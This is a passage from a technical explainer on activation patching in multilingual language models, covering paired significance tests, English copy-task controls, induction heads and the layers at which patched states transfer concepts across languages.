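| Right only without the patch | 10 | 60 |
| Wrong in both runs | 82 | 32 |
| Net improvement (points) | +3.9 | +3.9 |
| McNemar's statistic | 3.33 | 0.77 |

McNemar's test is a standard way to compare two sets of right and wrong answers to the same items. It uses only the items on which the two runs disagree. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), which applies the test to two methods of writing formal specifications, calls these items fixes and breaks. If the patch made no difference to accuracy overall, fixes and breaks should be about equally common, like heads and tails. With $g$ concepts gained and $l$ lost, the statistic is:

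$$\chi^2 = \frac{(g - l)^2}{g + l}$$

This gives 100/30, or 3.33, for the first pattern and 100/130, or 0.77, for the second. Neither is significant at the usual 5 per cent level, which requires a statistic above 3.84. Some researchers subtract 1 from the difference before squaring it, as in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026). This correction lowers the values to 2.70 and 0.62. An exact binomial test is safer when there are few disagreements, and it gives a p-value of about 0.10 for the first pattern.

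The first pattern suggests that the patch preserves most of the model's correct answers and fixes some of its mistakes. In the second, the model translates a noticeably different set of words correctly with the patch. That could happen if the patch helped with words that the model processes poorly and harmed rare ones, or if it changed the meaning used for many ambiguous words. The low statistic shows only that the gains do not clearly outnumber the losses. The patch still had an effect, since it turned 130 answers from right to wrong or the reverse.

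The researcher needs more concepts to establish the same net gain when the two runs disagree more often. If the proportions stayed the same, the first pattern would reach significance with about 295 concepts and the second with about 1,280. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives an extreme example from an ordinary benchmark comparison. Two models disagreed on 241 questions, and one came out ahead by a single question. By the usual formula, it would take about 2.4 million questions to determine which was better, so in practice the benchmark cannot settle it.

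Pairing can also reveal differences that confidence intervals obscure, because comparing each word with itself removes the variation that comes from some words being hard with or without a patch. If the patch had corrected 10 answers and spoiled none, the net difference would still be 3.9 points and the exact p-value would be 0.002, even though the 95 per cent intervals around 60.2 and 64.1 per cent overlap heavily. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) warns against judging such comparisons by overlapping intervals for this reason.

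Körner and colleagues show confidence intervals and net improvement, but they do not report how many concepts each patch gained and lost. They have the data to do so, because they ran the same 256 concepts in every condition. A repeated source concept probably gets the same baseline answer each time, so a test of these counts would count some evidence twice. The 24 language pairs and 26 checkpoints also make 624 comparisons, and about 31 of them would be significant at the 5 per cent level by chance even if patching never changed accuracy. A gain that persists across neighbouring checkpoints is more convincing than one significant result, although neighbouring checkpoints are not independent.

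### Accuracy on words the model already translates

Researchers can also take only the concepts that the model translates correctly without a patch and count how many it still translates correctly with one. In the example, the model keeps 144 of 154 (94 per cent) in the first pattern and 94 of 154 (61 per cent) in the second, although net improvement is the same in both.

It also bears more directly on whether languages share a representation. The model can produce each of these words, so a missing word in the output language can't explain a failure. If the model fails to produce 39 per cent of them after patching, the inserted state is a poor substitute for the input word in many cases, even though the total score has risen.

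The restriction has its own drawbacks. It ignores gains, which are 20 of the 102 previously wrong answers in the first pattern and 70 in the second. For Swahili-English it would leave very few words, probably unusual ones. In French-English, some of the 154 may be words like "pollution", which the model can get right by copying. The set also grows as the model learns, so a curve over training would compare easy words at the start with harder ones later, unless the researcher fixed the set in advance.

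For Chinese and Russian output, choosing the concepts that the model translates correctly from English would avoid some of these problems. With Chinese output, for example, a concept would qualify even if the model mistranslated it from Swahili. The set would then be the same for every input language and would include most of the words that the model can write in Chinese. Copying could not produce a right answer, because the scripts differ.

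## The same-language copy task

The unpatched baseline measures how well the model translates a word given in the prompt, but not the quality of the inserted state. If an averaged patch from Finnish, Polish and other languages performs poorly, the model may lack a shared representation of the concept, or it may have weak states for those particular words. Körner and colleagues therefore also patch from English, EuroLLM's strongest language, using a prompt in which the model only has to repeat a word.

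### The English-English prompt

For the source concept CURTAIN, the prompt looks like this:

```
English: "pollution" - English: "pollution"
(three more examples)
English: "bone" - English: "bone"
English: "curtain" - English: "
```

The researchers save the state at the last token of "curtain" and write it into the same target prompts as their other patches. The right answer is "curtain" when the output language is English and the Chinese word for curtain when the output language is Chinese.

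Körner and colleagues describe this setting as a control task and a strong baseline because English dominates EuroLLM's training data. That data presumably contains "curtain" far more often than Finnish "verho", so the model's state for the English word should be well formed. The source run also involves no translation, so weak performance in a second language can't affect it. If even this patch fails, the likely causes are the patching procedure, the output language, or a lack of shared representations.

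The name "copy task" is slightly misleading, because the researchers take the state for the patch before the model copies anything. The model copies at the end of the prompt, after the open quotation mark. The state comes from "curtain", several tokens earlier, so it can't depend on the answer.

Accuracy on the copy prompt is weak evidence of the patch's quality. EuroLLM copied the words consistently by its second checkpoint, but a model can copy a string without extracting its meaning. The unpatched English-Chinese score is a better check on the English states, since the model can translate "curtain" into Chinese only if it has extracted some meaning from the word.

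### Earlier copy prompts

The format comes from the repetition task that Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) used in *Do Llamas Work in English?* They wanted to know whether Llama 2 models pass through English internally when neither the question nor the answer is in English. In their Chinese repetition prompt, four example lines repeat the words for virtue, seat, snow and mountain, and the model then has to repeat the word for flower. The matching translation prompt replaces the word on the left of each line with its French equivalent.

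They used the logit lens and did no patching. At every layer, this technique converts the state at the end of the prompt directly into word probabilities, as if it had come from the top layer. When the model translated into Chinese, the English word became likely around the middle layers, and the Chinese word overtook it only in the last few. When the model repeated a Chinese word, the probabilities of the English and Chinese words rose together.

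Wendler and colleagues describe repetition as purely syntactic, unlike translation, which requires meaning. Yet in German, French and Russian, the English word tended to appear first, though less clearly than in the other tasks. They suggest that a model may need some semantic understanding to recognise that the task is to copy. They also suspect that tokenisation has an effect. All their Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55 per cent of the French words, 43 per cent of the German and 13 per cent of the Russian.

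Bayazit and colleagues returned to copy prompts in September 2026, with 414 prompts in six languages. They also read the state at the end of the prompt in Llama 2 7B, Aya-23-8B and Apertus 8B. In all three models, copy prompts gave a sharper late-layer signal for the prompt's language than translation or cloze prompts. The cloze results had lower peaks and more competing languages. Since a model can copy a word without retrieving the concept, a strong Hindi signal in a Hindi copy prompt is weak evidence that the model represents the concept in Hindi.

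Their result doesn't apply directly to concept patches, since they made no interventions and read the state at a different position. At the end of a copy prompt the model is computing its answer, whereas at the input word it has only just processed that word. Still, the state at the input word must encode the word's identity in some form, which matters when the word is also the right answer.

### "Control task" in probing research

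The term "control task" has an older meaning in research on probes. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's internal states. High accuracy can be misleading, because the probe itself may have learned the property. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that memorises that "walk" is a verb.

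Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They give every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word appears, and train the same kind of probe to predict it. The random tags have no linguistic basis, so the probe has to memorise them. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

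$$\text{Selectivity} = \text{Acc}_{\text{linguistic}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{control}}$$

Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, with 45 part-of-speech tags. A linear probe predicted the real tags with 97.2 per cent accuracy and random ones with 71.2 per cent, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A more flexible probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3 per cent on the real tags and 92.8 per cent on the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. This second probe could have reached its accuracy on the real tags largely by memorising.

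The English copy patch is a positive control, so researchers hope for a high score, whereas a high score on a random-label task, a negative control, is a warning. Concept patching involves no trained probe that could memorise labels. Its closest equivalent to the random-label task is the mismatched patch.

Random-label tasks remain in use, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them as the standard remedy for over-flexible probes. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a lookup table with no learned parameters would do very well on them. The table returns each word's tag from the training set and guesses the most common tag for new words. If 3 per cent of the test words were new and the guess were wrong 85 per cent of the time, the table would still be right for more than 97 per cent of the test words.

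Another objection is more relevant to copy patches. Hewitt and Liang designed the control so that its score would depend only on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the random tags dropped substantially when the states came from a model with random weights. The control score therefore also depended on the model's states, because some states make it easier to tell words apart. Similarly, the English copy patch's score is supposed to reflect how well the model represents the concept, but it may also reflect how easily the model can recover the word itself.

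### Results in three models

Körner and colleagues ran the copy-task patch alongside the averaged patch at every EuroLLM checkpoint. With English output, the copy-task patch was at first the strongest setting for all eight input languages, though the averaged patch was nearly as strong. With Chinese or Russian output, the copy-task patch consistently matched the averaged patch or did worse. This surprised the researchers, who had expected Chinese and Russian to be well aligned with English.

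They repeated the experiment with English output in two larger models. Apertus 8B has 1,811 languages in its training data. OLMo-2 7B was trained on an English corpus, and its modest ability in other languages probably comes from non-English text that its developers included by accident. Averaged patches worked in both models, but in OLMo-2 the copy-task patch was generally stronger than the averaged one, especially at the start of training. The gap was much smaller in Apertus, as it was in EuroLLM.

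| Model | Output language | Copy-task patch compared with averaged patch |
|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-1.7B | English | Stronger at first, but not by much |
| EuroLLM-1.7B | Chinese, Russian | Level or worse |
| OLMo-2 7B | English | Generally stronger, especially early on |
| Apertus 8B | English | Much smaller difference than in OLMo-2 |

The training data is the obvious explanation, but the timing of the checkpoints could also matter. A model trained almost entirely on English should have good English states and poor ones for Finnish or Polish, and an average of poor states will also be poor. However, OLMo-2's first checkpoint comes after only 1 billion tokens, much earlier than EuroLLM's or Apertus's. The lead in OLMo-2 was largest early in training, so the other two models may have had a similar lead before their first checkpoints.

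The comparison helps test the hypothesis that a model first builds a separate concept space (a system of internal states for word meanings) for each language and only gradually merges them. If so, an early English-specific space should give the copy-task patch a large advantage in English output, because states from Finnish and Polish would be of little use there. EuroLLM showed only a small advantage, and Körner and colleagues conclude that language-specific concept spaces do not strongly precede the shared one.

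### Word form and meaning

When the output is in English, "curtain" is both the word in the source prompt and the correct answer. The patch could succeed by transferring the meaning CURTAIN, which the model then expresses in English, or by transferring only the identity of the word, which the model then repeats. Repeating the word requires no concept, so a made-up word might work just as well.

When the output should be in Chinese or Russian, repeating "curtain" is a failure. A copy-task patch that produces the Chinese or Russian word must have transferred something about the meaning, since the source prompt contains neither language. The Chinese and Russian results are therefore the ones that test whether the model can use its English states in other languages. They suggest that it can, since the copy-task patch often worked about as well in these languages as a patch averaged over several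 languages.

Exact-match scoring also favours the copy-task patch in English. The expected answer comes from the same dictionary entry as the source word, so a model that repeats the source word always gives the expected answer. An averaged patch can transfer the right meaning and still be marked wrong because the model outputs a synonym, such as "foreigner" for "outlander". If this happened for 5 per cent of the concepts with the averaged patch and never with the copy-task patch, the copy-task patch would score 5 points higher even if both transferred the meaning equally well.

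A copy prompt with made-up words would test whether patching can transfer a word's form without its meaning. If the source word were "blicket" and the patched French-English prompt produced "blicket", the model would have reproduced a word for which it has no concept. Failure would suggest that the English successes depend on meaning, or at least on the model having learned the word.

### Two routes for copying

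Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) provide evidence in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* that models can copy in both of these ways. They studied induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier passage resembling the current one and help the model continue in the same way. Some of these heads copy one token at a time, while others, which they call concept induction heads, copy the meaning of a whole word.

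To find the two kinds, they gave the model a random sequence of tokens, then a word or a random string, then the same random sequence again. A model that can copy should now continue with the word or string. In a second version of the prompt, they replaced the first half with other random tokens, so there was nothing useful to copy. They then patched the output of one head from the first version into the second and measured how much the right continuation gained:

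$$\text{Token copying}(h) = \underset{r}{\text{mean}}\,\big[P(r_1 \mid \text{patch } h) - P(r_1 \mid \text{no patch})\big]$$

$$\text{Concept copying}(h) = \underset{c}{\text{mean}}\,\big[P(c_2 \mid \text{patch } h) - P(c_2 \mid \text{no patch})\big]$$

Here $h$ is the head, $r_1$ is the first token of a random string, and $c_2$ is the second token of a real word or name. For "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing", the researchers patch the head just before "w" and check whether "ax" becomes more likely one step later. A head that only copies the next token would make "w" more likely but not "ax", so a head that raises the probability of both is probably carrying the whole word.

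The scores are small for any single head. The highest concept score in Llama 2 7B was 0.0011, about a tenth of a percentage point and ten times the next highest. In the four models tested, the two scores were either unrelated or negatively correlated, so heads that are good at one kind of copying are not usually good at the other.

Token-copying heads attend to the next token, while concept-copying heads attend to the last token of the next word, where models tend to gather the meaning of a multi-token word.

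Feucht and colleagues then ablated the top heads of each kind, replacing their outputs with averages over unrelated text so that they no longer carried information about the prompt. The model saw a list of ten words followed by a second list that gave their translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies, and had to supply the last entry. They ran 1,024 prompts per task. In Llama 2 7B, the results were as follows:

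| Task | Without token-copying heads | Without concept-copying heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense | Fails | Largely unaffected |
| Copying English words | Largely unaffected | Largely unaffected |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Largely unaffected | Accuracy drops |

The model can still copy English after either ablation because each route works without the other. When the researchers removed 32 token-copying heads and asked the model to copy a whole sentence, it kept most of the meaning but changed some of the wording, such as "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines".

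A correct answer to an English-English prompt therefore doesn't show which route the model used. Nonsense copying and translation can separate the two routes because each task depends on a different one.

The division is less clear in other models. In Pythia-6.9b, removing the token-copying heads also damaged translation. In OLMo-2 7B, removing the concept-copying heads also damaged nonsense copying, and some of its strongest concept-copying heads had copied single tokens earlier in training. English copy patches had their clearest advantage in this model, particularly early on. The overlap may be part of the reason, since a head that carries both form and meaning could pass on the English word itself. But nobody has tested this, and the lack of foreign text in OLMo-2's training data would also explain the advantage.

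### Separating meaning from output language

In another experiment, Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of groups of concept-copying heads at the end of a Spanish-Italian prompt and patched them in at the end of a Japanese-Chinese one. Llama 2 7B then gave the Spanish prompt's word in Chinese. When that word meant "child", for example, the model output the Chinese word for "child". The effect was strongest when they patched the top 80 heads.

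Dumas and colleagues never got this result at the same position, because they patched the whole residual stream, which also transferred the output language. Patching only selected heads leaves out most of that language information.

Feucht and colleagues also did the reverse by patching function vector heads, which carry information about the task. When they patched these heads from a French-English prompt into a German-Russian one, the model kept the German word's meaning but answered in English. A similar patch from Spanish-Italian to Japanese-Chinese did not switch the answer to Italian, so the effect depends on the languages. The separation also holds for groups of heads but not for every individual head. In both Llama models, the same head had the highest concept-copying score and the highest function vector score.

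These results support the idea behind concept patching, that a model can process the meaning of a word separately from the language of the answer. They also suggest how a patch at the input word reaches the answer. Concept-copying heads attend to the ends of words, and Körner and colleagues insert their patch at the last token of the word. Token-copying heads would have more difficulty carrying the patch to the answer. If "triomphe" has several tokens, its first token is unpatched, and a head that copies from there would start to write "triomphe". If "curtain" has several tokens, the state at its last token mainly identifies the end of the word, but the answer should start with the beginning.

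Token copying should therefore help the English patch mostly when the source and target words are both single tokens. If it explains the early lead of the copy-task patch, that lead should mostly disappear in other pairs. Checking this would only require sorting the existing results by the number of tokens in each word. The prediction assumes that EuroLLM has heads like those in the Llama models, and that the last token's state contains little information about the whole word's spelling.

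### Copying before translating

EuroLLM learns to copy before it learns to translate well. Körner, Matveev and colleagues tracked this process more closely in their own 1.7B model, saving a checkpoint every 185 million tokens. They trained it on nine languages without targeted translation data.

After 9.5 billion training tokens, the model could repeat words with 94.1 per cent accuracy, averaged over the languages. At around 11 billion, it first correctly translated words that share no tokens with their translations. Between 7 and 15 billion tokens, wrongly copied words made up as much as 56.3 per cent of its answers to translation prompts. At first it mostly copied words from the solved examples. After about 7.5 billion tokens, it more often copied the word it was supposed to translate, which at least indicates that it was attending to the right part of the prompt. Copying then declined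 as translation improved, but overall translation accuracy was only 32.1 per cent at the end of training.

The researchers consider the copying mechanism useful but applied too broadly. Copying gives the right answer when two languages share a word, such as Spanish and Italian "ala" (wing). The model learned these fully overlapping pairs first. Copying gives the wrong answer for most other pairs, including homographs.

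A default tendency to copy can therefore affect patched runs too. Suppose an early checkpoint tends to copy the word at the input position of the French-English prompt. Without a patch, it outputs "triomphe". With a patch from the English copy task, it may output "curtain", which counts as a success. With a patch from a Spanish-Chinese prompt, copying would produce "cortina", which counts as a failure. The English patch would then produce the most English output because the model copies, even if all the patches transferred the concept equally well.

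In Chinese output, the habit would produce "curtain" and lower the English patch's score. This matches the overall pattern in EuroLLM, where the copy-task patch leads early in English but is level or behind in Chinese and Russian. An English state might also push the model towards answering in English, with much the same effect. Counting the English words among the wrong Chinese and Russian answers would show whether either happens.

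However, copying cannot explain most of EuroLLM's success in English. The averaged patch did almost as well from the start, even though its source prompts contain no English. Some words in those prompts are spelled as in English, but the averages also include languages such as Chinese and Russian, where those words look different.

### How well the inference holds up

Copying, exact-match scoring and an English-specific concept space would all increase the copy-task patch's lead when the output is in English. That lead was small in EuroLLM, so none of them is likely to have had a large effect. In this respect the comparison is stricter than it looks, and it supports Körner and colleagues' conclusion.

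But the copy-task patch is also a single state from one prompt, while the averaged patch for French-English combines 42 states, and this difference works in the opposite direction. Averaging removes noise, so it could raise the score of the non-English states and hide a real advantage for English. Suppose a patch from one non-English pair induced 50 per cent of the concepts, the average of 42 pairs 65 per cent, and the English copy task 68 per cent. The copy task would then lead the average by 3 points, but a comparable single patch by 18.

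A fairer test would compare the English patch with individual pairs such as Finnish-Polish. Alternatively, the researchers could average the state for "curtain" over many English-English prompts with different solved examples. That would remove noise from the examples while keeping whatever is specific to English.

The same difference makes the results for Chinese and Russian harder to interpret. The copy-task patch may have done worse in these languages because English states fit them less well than expected, or because a single state is noisier than an average.

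Equal scores in Chinese would not by themselves be evidence of a shared space either. If EuroLLM kept a separate space for each language, English and Finnish states should both fail to produce Chinese words and score equally low. The stronger evidence is that averaged patches did as well as the unpatched baseline in most language pairs. To look for an early Chinese-specific space, one could patch from a Chinese-Chinese copy prompt, but it would have the same word-form problem in Chinese output that the English copy prompt has in English output.

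Finally, EuroLLM's first checkpoint may come too late to show which kind of concept space formed first. By that checkpoint, at 48 billion tokens, EuroLLM had been trained on more than four times as much text as Körner, Matveev and colleagues' model had when it first translated words without shared tokens. The two models' training data differ, so the timing may not carry over, but EuroLLM could have gone through a brief English-specific stage before its first checkpoint. OLMo-2's checkpoints start early enough, and the English patch did lead at first in that model. But because the output was English and the training data was almost entirely English, that lead could reflect either an English concept space or simple copying of the word.

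## What the patch replaces and what it leaves in place

A copy-task patch and an averaged patch insert states from different sources but overwrite the same part of the target run. In the Estonian-French prompt for SKIRT, that part is the residual stream at the last token of "seelik", from the starting layer to the top. The rest of the run is still based on a prompt about a skirt, so the model may respond to a mixture of "seelik" and the patched-in word.

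### What the later tokens read

Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. If a prompt has 80 tokens, the run produces 80 × 32 = 2,560 states, and a patch that starts at the output of layer 10 replaces 22 of them, less than 1 per cent. The patch can affect the answer only through the tokens after the word, which are the closing quotation mark, the dash, the label "Français", the colon and the opening quotation mark. Each layer's attention uses the output of the layer below, so these tokens still attend to the states for "seelik" in every layer up to 10 and attend to those for the source word from layer 11 onward.

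Several things from the target prompt stay in place:

- The text before the word, including the solved examples and the language labels.
- Any earlier tokens of the target word. If the tokeniser splits "seelik" into "see" and "lik", the patch replaces the state at "lik" and leaves "see" alone at every layer.
- The last token's own states below the starting layer.
- Whatever the later tokens have already read from those lower states. Layers add to the residual stream, so this information travels upward unless a later layer cancels it.

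The patch leaves the examples in place by design, because the model needs them to know that it should answer in French. Qian and Scherrer found some evidence that the states of the text being translated have little influence on the output language. When they replaced these states with states from a prompt with the same text but a different output language, the probability of the reference translation did not change.

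If "veski" has two tokens, the patch moves only the state at the second token to the target prompt and leaves the state at the first in the source run. In ordinary translation, later tokens can attend to both.

How much this matters depends on how well the last token represents the whole word. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) split common English words that are normally one token into pieces and fed them to Llama 2 7B. They compared the state at the last piece with the state for the intact word, both read near the final layer. The pieces "po" and "or" gave a state close to that of "poor", while "err" and "or" gave a poor match for "error". They then patched from the "poor" run into the "error" run at the shared piece "or". Across such pairs, replacing only the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer) moved the final state 53 per cent of the way towards the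 source word. No other single component had a larger effect.

Longer words take more layers. When Busigin and Pinter replaced the whole residual stream at a word's last piece, the patch closed 80 per cent of the gap by layer 2 for two-piece words and by layer 6 for six-piece words. A patch from layer 10 should therefore carry the whole word, at least for words like these.

The last token of a rare word may not represent the whole word. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) reports that the full word can usually be decoded from the last token after three to five layers, but some words need up to 15, and 23 per cent of multi-token words can never be decoded this way. A word like "acetylcholine" is more likely to be in this group than "poor".

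### When the patch starts near the bottom

Suppose both words are single tokens, and the researcher overwrites every state of "seelik", starting before the first layer, with the states of "molino" from one Spanish-English prompt. Later tokens then receive no information from "seelik". This is almost the same as replacing "seelik" with "molino" in the text of the Estonian-French prompt, except that the model computed the "molino" states after processing Spanish-English examples.

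If the model answers "moulin", then at the later tokens it must have taken the concept from the word's position and the output language from elsewhere. But the result doesn't show that Spanish and French share a representation of MILL. A model that represented the word in a purely Spanish form and translated it into French with a separate mechanism would give the same answer. Dumas and colleagues acknowledge that this applies to all their patches from a single source prompt, and base their argument for shared representations on averaged patches instead.

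*how to think about activation patching* makes a similar point about zeroing the input tokens, which would destroy the model's performance without teaching the researcher much, because any working model's output depends on its input.

The obvious control is to type the foreign word into the target prompt and run the model without a patch. If "molino" in the Estonian-French prompt yields "moulin" as often as the patch does, the patching result shows little beyond the model's ability to translate a word in an unexpected language. Neither Dumas and colleagues nor Körner and colleagues report this comparison for translation.

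A patch could work better than a typed word when the spelling is ambiguous. French "coin", typed into an English-Russian prompt, looks like the English word for money. The model computes the state for "coin" in a French-Spanish prompt with the French label and examples in context, so that state is more likely to carry the meaning CORNER.

Starting the patch at a higher layer makes the test more demanding. By layer 14, the model has already processed the source word extensively, and the later tokens have had many chances to attend to "seelik". If the patch still works, the states from layer 14 upward are enough to supply the concept, and the later tokens' states had not yet fixed it as SKIRT.

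Even then, the result does not show that the concept forms at layer 14. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate why with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words. Both are necessary, but patching the neuron alone restores the answer because its saved value already reflects the head's output. The state at "molino" likewise reflects the output of all the layers below it.

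Patches that start at different layers overlap, so success across a range of starting layers can be weaker evidence than it seems. A patch from layer 5 onward overwrites everything that a patch from layer 14 onward does, plus nine more layers, so if the layer 14 patch works, the layer 5 patch usually should too. Neither result shows that patching a single layer would be enough. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), a patch through all later layers produced the intended answer on every prompt in two models, while a patch at one layer had almost no effect.

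### Layer by layer at the end of the prompt

In their first experiment, Dumas and colleagues patched one layer at a time at the end of the prompt, from a German-Italian prompt for BOOK into a French-Chinese prompt for LEMON. The table shows their results for Llama 2 7B alongside those of their later patch at the word, which covers the starting layer and all layers above it.

| Position of the patch | Layer, or starting layer | Most likely answer |
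|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 0–11 | Chinese word for lemon |
| End of the prompt | 12–16 | Italian "limone" (lemon) |
| End of the prompt | 17–31 | Italian "libro" (book) |
| The word being translated | 0–15 | Chinese word for book |
| The word being translated | 16–31 | Chinese word for lemon |

A layer 5 patch at the end of the prompt replaces one state and leaves the states of all earlier tokens in the French-Chinese prompt unchanged. Higher layers can still read the output language from the examples and the concept from the French word for lemon, so the model recovers completely.

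By layer 12, the state at the end of the source prompt already specifies Italian, and the model no longer uses the target prompt to change the language. The state does not yet contain the concept, so the model gets LEMON from the unpatched French word. In the highest layers, the inserted state contains both BOOK and Italian, leaving little for the model to read from the target prompt.

Patching at this position could produce the Chinese word for book only if there were a layer where the state already contained the concept but not the output language. Llama 2 7B determines the language first, so there is no such layer. A patch at the word itself can change the concept without overwriting the later tokens, where the model determines that the output should be in Chinese.

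Dumas and colleagues checked the timing with another target prompt, in which the model only has to repeat whatever comes at the end ("king king", "hello hello"). When they inserted the final state from a German-Italian prompt, the model could name the source concept in Italian from layer 16 onward. The patch at the word stops working at the same layer. The two experiments overwrite different positions, so their agreement is good evidence that the concept begins to reach the end of the prompt at about this depth.

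The sequence is less distinct in three other models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, where the middle stage (the target concept in the source language) was weaker. Dumas and colleagues suggest that these models compute the language and the concept in layers that overlap more. They also mention a parallel study of factual recall that found the opposite order.

In more recent experiments, Qian and Scherrer patched one layer at a time at the end of translation prompts in a 34-layer Gemma 3 model. The patch switched the output to English at layers 15 to 16 and began to transfer the content of the sentence at layer 17, but it could not select a particular language other than English until about layer 24. In Llama 2 7B, by contrast, the patch could switch the answer to Italian before it could change the concept.

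If Gemma also follows this order for single words, a patch at the end of the prompt between layers 17 and 23 might produce the source concept in the target language, an outcome Dumas and colleagues never saw in Llama 2 7B. This remains an open question because Qian and Scherrer translated whole sentences and used the same sentence in the source and target prompts of their main comparison. Either way, a layer that suits one model may be too high or too low in another.

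### How late a patch at the word can start

In EuroLLM, a patch at the word works reliably if it starts at about layer 14 or earlier. Körner and colleagues also tried starting layers as low as 6, and the resulting net-improvement curves followed the layer 10 curve as closely as those for higher layers did. At layer 16, the correlation had vanished for French input but not for Swahili, and it was between 0.63 and 0.74 for Polish, Russian, Estonian and Finnish.

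The curves all share a baseline, but their correlations still help to judge what remains of the target word. A patch from layer 6 removes "seelik" from four layers where a patch from layer 10 leaves it available to later tokens. If those layers passed on much of the target concept, and increasingly so as the model learned, the two curves should diverge. They do not, but a constant loss at every checkpoint would also leave the correlation unchanged.

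Körner and colleagues kept layer 10 for Apertus 8B and OLMo-2 7B, which have more layers than EuroLLM, and call this a conservative choice. It is conservative in that the patch is unlikely to come too late. But the patch also starts earlier relative to the model's depth and is closer to replacing the word in the prompt, so a success is somewhat weaker evidence.

### The same-pair patch

The same-pair patch is the most direct test of whether moving a state does damage. Its source prompt is identical to the unpatched baseline's prompt, including the solved examples, so the model processes the source word equally well in both cases.

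Körner and colleagues found that patched accuracy was similar to or lower than the baseline, particularly for languages with less training data. They concluded that the patch does not entirely overwrite the information from the target prompt.

The pattern across languages is more striking than it first appears. With $r$ and $w$ as before (the shares that the model can read and write), let $m$ be the share of correctly read concepts that survive the move. Then:

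$$\text{Acc}_{\text{unpatched}} = r\,w \qquad \text{Acc}_{\text{same-pair}} = r\,m\,w \qquad m = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{same-pair}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{unpatched}}}$$

With invented baselines of 86 per cent for French-English and 54 per cent for Estonian-English, French would lose about 9 percentage points and Estonian about 5 if 90 per cent of concepts survived the move in both. Equal damage should therefore lower the stronger language's score more. If the weaker languages lose more instead, the move itself does more harm there.

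Leftover tokens of the target word could explain this. Tokenisers generally split words more finely in languages that are rare in their training text, so more of "seelik" than of "jupe" may remain after the patch. Later tokens could then recover SKIRT from either the word's last token or its earlier ones. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this to an OR gate, in which disrupting one input has no effect while the other still works. They also describe backup components that become active when others are disrupted, and in one study these restored about 70 per cent of the lost effect.

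But when the source word is split into more tokens, the patch also copies less of it. If the last token of "veski" does not represent the whole word, the baseline can still read the earlier tokens, whereas the patched run cannot. Accuracy would then fall because the patch copies too little, even without interference from the target word. Körner and colleagues do not discuss this explanation, and the accuracy scores cannot distinguish it from theirs.

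The states of the last token below layer 10, and the information later tokens have read from them, are a less obvious explanation for the difference between languages, because every language pair has them. They might still cause more errors where the model is already unsure of the answer. If "moulin" scores only slightly above its nearest competitor, a slight disturbance could be enough to change the answer.

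The averaged patch starts at the same layer and leaves exactly the same parts of the target prompt in place, yet it matched or beat the baseline in most language pairs. The remaining parts therefore do not prevent a good patch from working, which makes weak or incomplete source states a more plausible explanation for the same-pair losses. But interference from those parts could still lower the averaged patch's accuracy without taking it below the baseline. For example, the patch could deliver the right concept 89 per cent of the time, lose a tenth of that to interference, and still reach 80 per cent, well above the 60 per cent of Estonian words that the model reads correctly.

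The wrong answers would be more informative than the score. Interference from the target word should produce words for skirt, or perhaps for other clothes, while an incomplete copy of "veski" should produce near misses for mill or words that share its last token. Körner and colleagues had native speakers label errors only for the averaged patch. Researchers could also restrict the comparison to pairs in which both words are single tokens. If the loss disappeared, the earlier tokens of one word or the other would be responsible. If it remained, starting the patch at layer 0 would show whether the lower layers were responsible.

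A simpler check keeps the concept the same. The researcher would take the state for SKIRT from an Estonian-French prompt with different solved examples and insert it into the Estonian-French prompt for SKIRT. The patch would then introduce no competing concept, and the word's earlier tokens would match the concept in the patched state. Any fall in accuracy would have to come from the mismatch between the state and its new examples.

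### Writing definitions from a patched state

Dumas and colleagues' definition experiment starts at the bottom of the stack and overwrites the word at all layers. It therefore comes close to word replacement, and one of its comparisons tests exactly that. The target prompt gives several words with their definitions and then a new word:

```
"apple": "Fruit with red or yellow or green skin"
(more examples)
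"ant": "
```

The patch replaces the state at the last token of "ant" with the mean state for another concept. The task is harder to pass by accident than single-word translation, because the model must produce a whole phrase. It also has to keep to the inserted concept while "ant" remains in the text.

Four comparisons help to interpret the score, which is a definition's similarity to the average of the dictionary definitions in BabelNet.

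A definition drawn at random from the dictionary shows how high a good answer scores. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers excluded that definition from the average it was scored against. Two correct definitions of ANT can use quite different words, so even a human-written definition falls short of a perfect similarity score. A patched definition that scores somewhat below perfect may therefore be as good as the dictionary's.

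Ordinary prompting is the counterpart of the unpatched baseline. It gives the model the source word in the language of the target prompt and shows how well the model can define the concept without a patch.

For word replacement, the researchers typed the source word into the target prompt in a randomly chosen source language. An English prompt for definitions might end with the Finnish word for book, for example. If this worked as well as the patch, the experiment would show only that the model can define foreign words. If the patch did better, the model must have gained something from the processing in the source prompts or from averaging across them.

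The last comparison is the bare source word in the target language, scored as though it were a definition. The word "book" is fairly similar in meaning to a definition of a book, so a patched model could score reasonably well by only naming the concept. A patched definition has to score higher than the bare word to show that the model can describe the concept.

Dumas and colleagues also measured the similarity to definitions of other concepts, which gives a rough floor. Without that floor, a similarity of 0.5 would be hard to interpret, because any two dictionary definitions in the same language may be somewhat similar.

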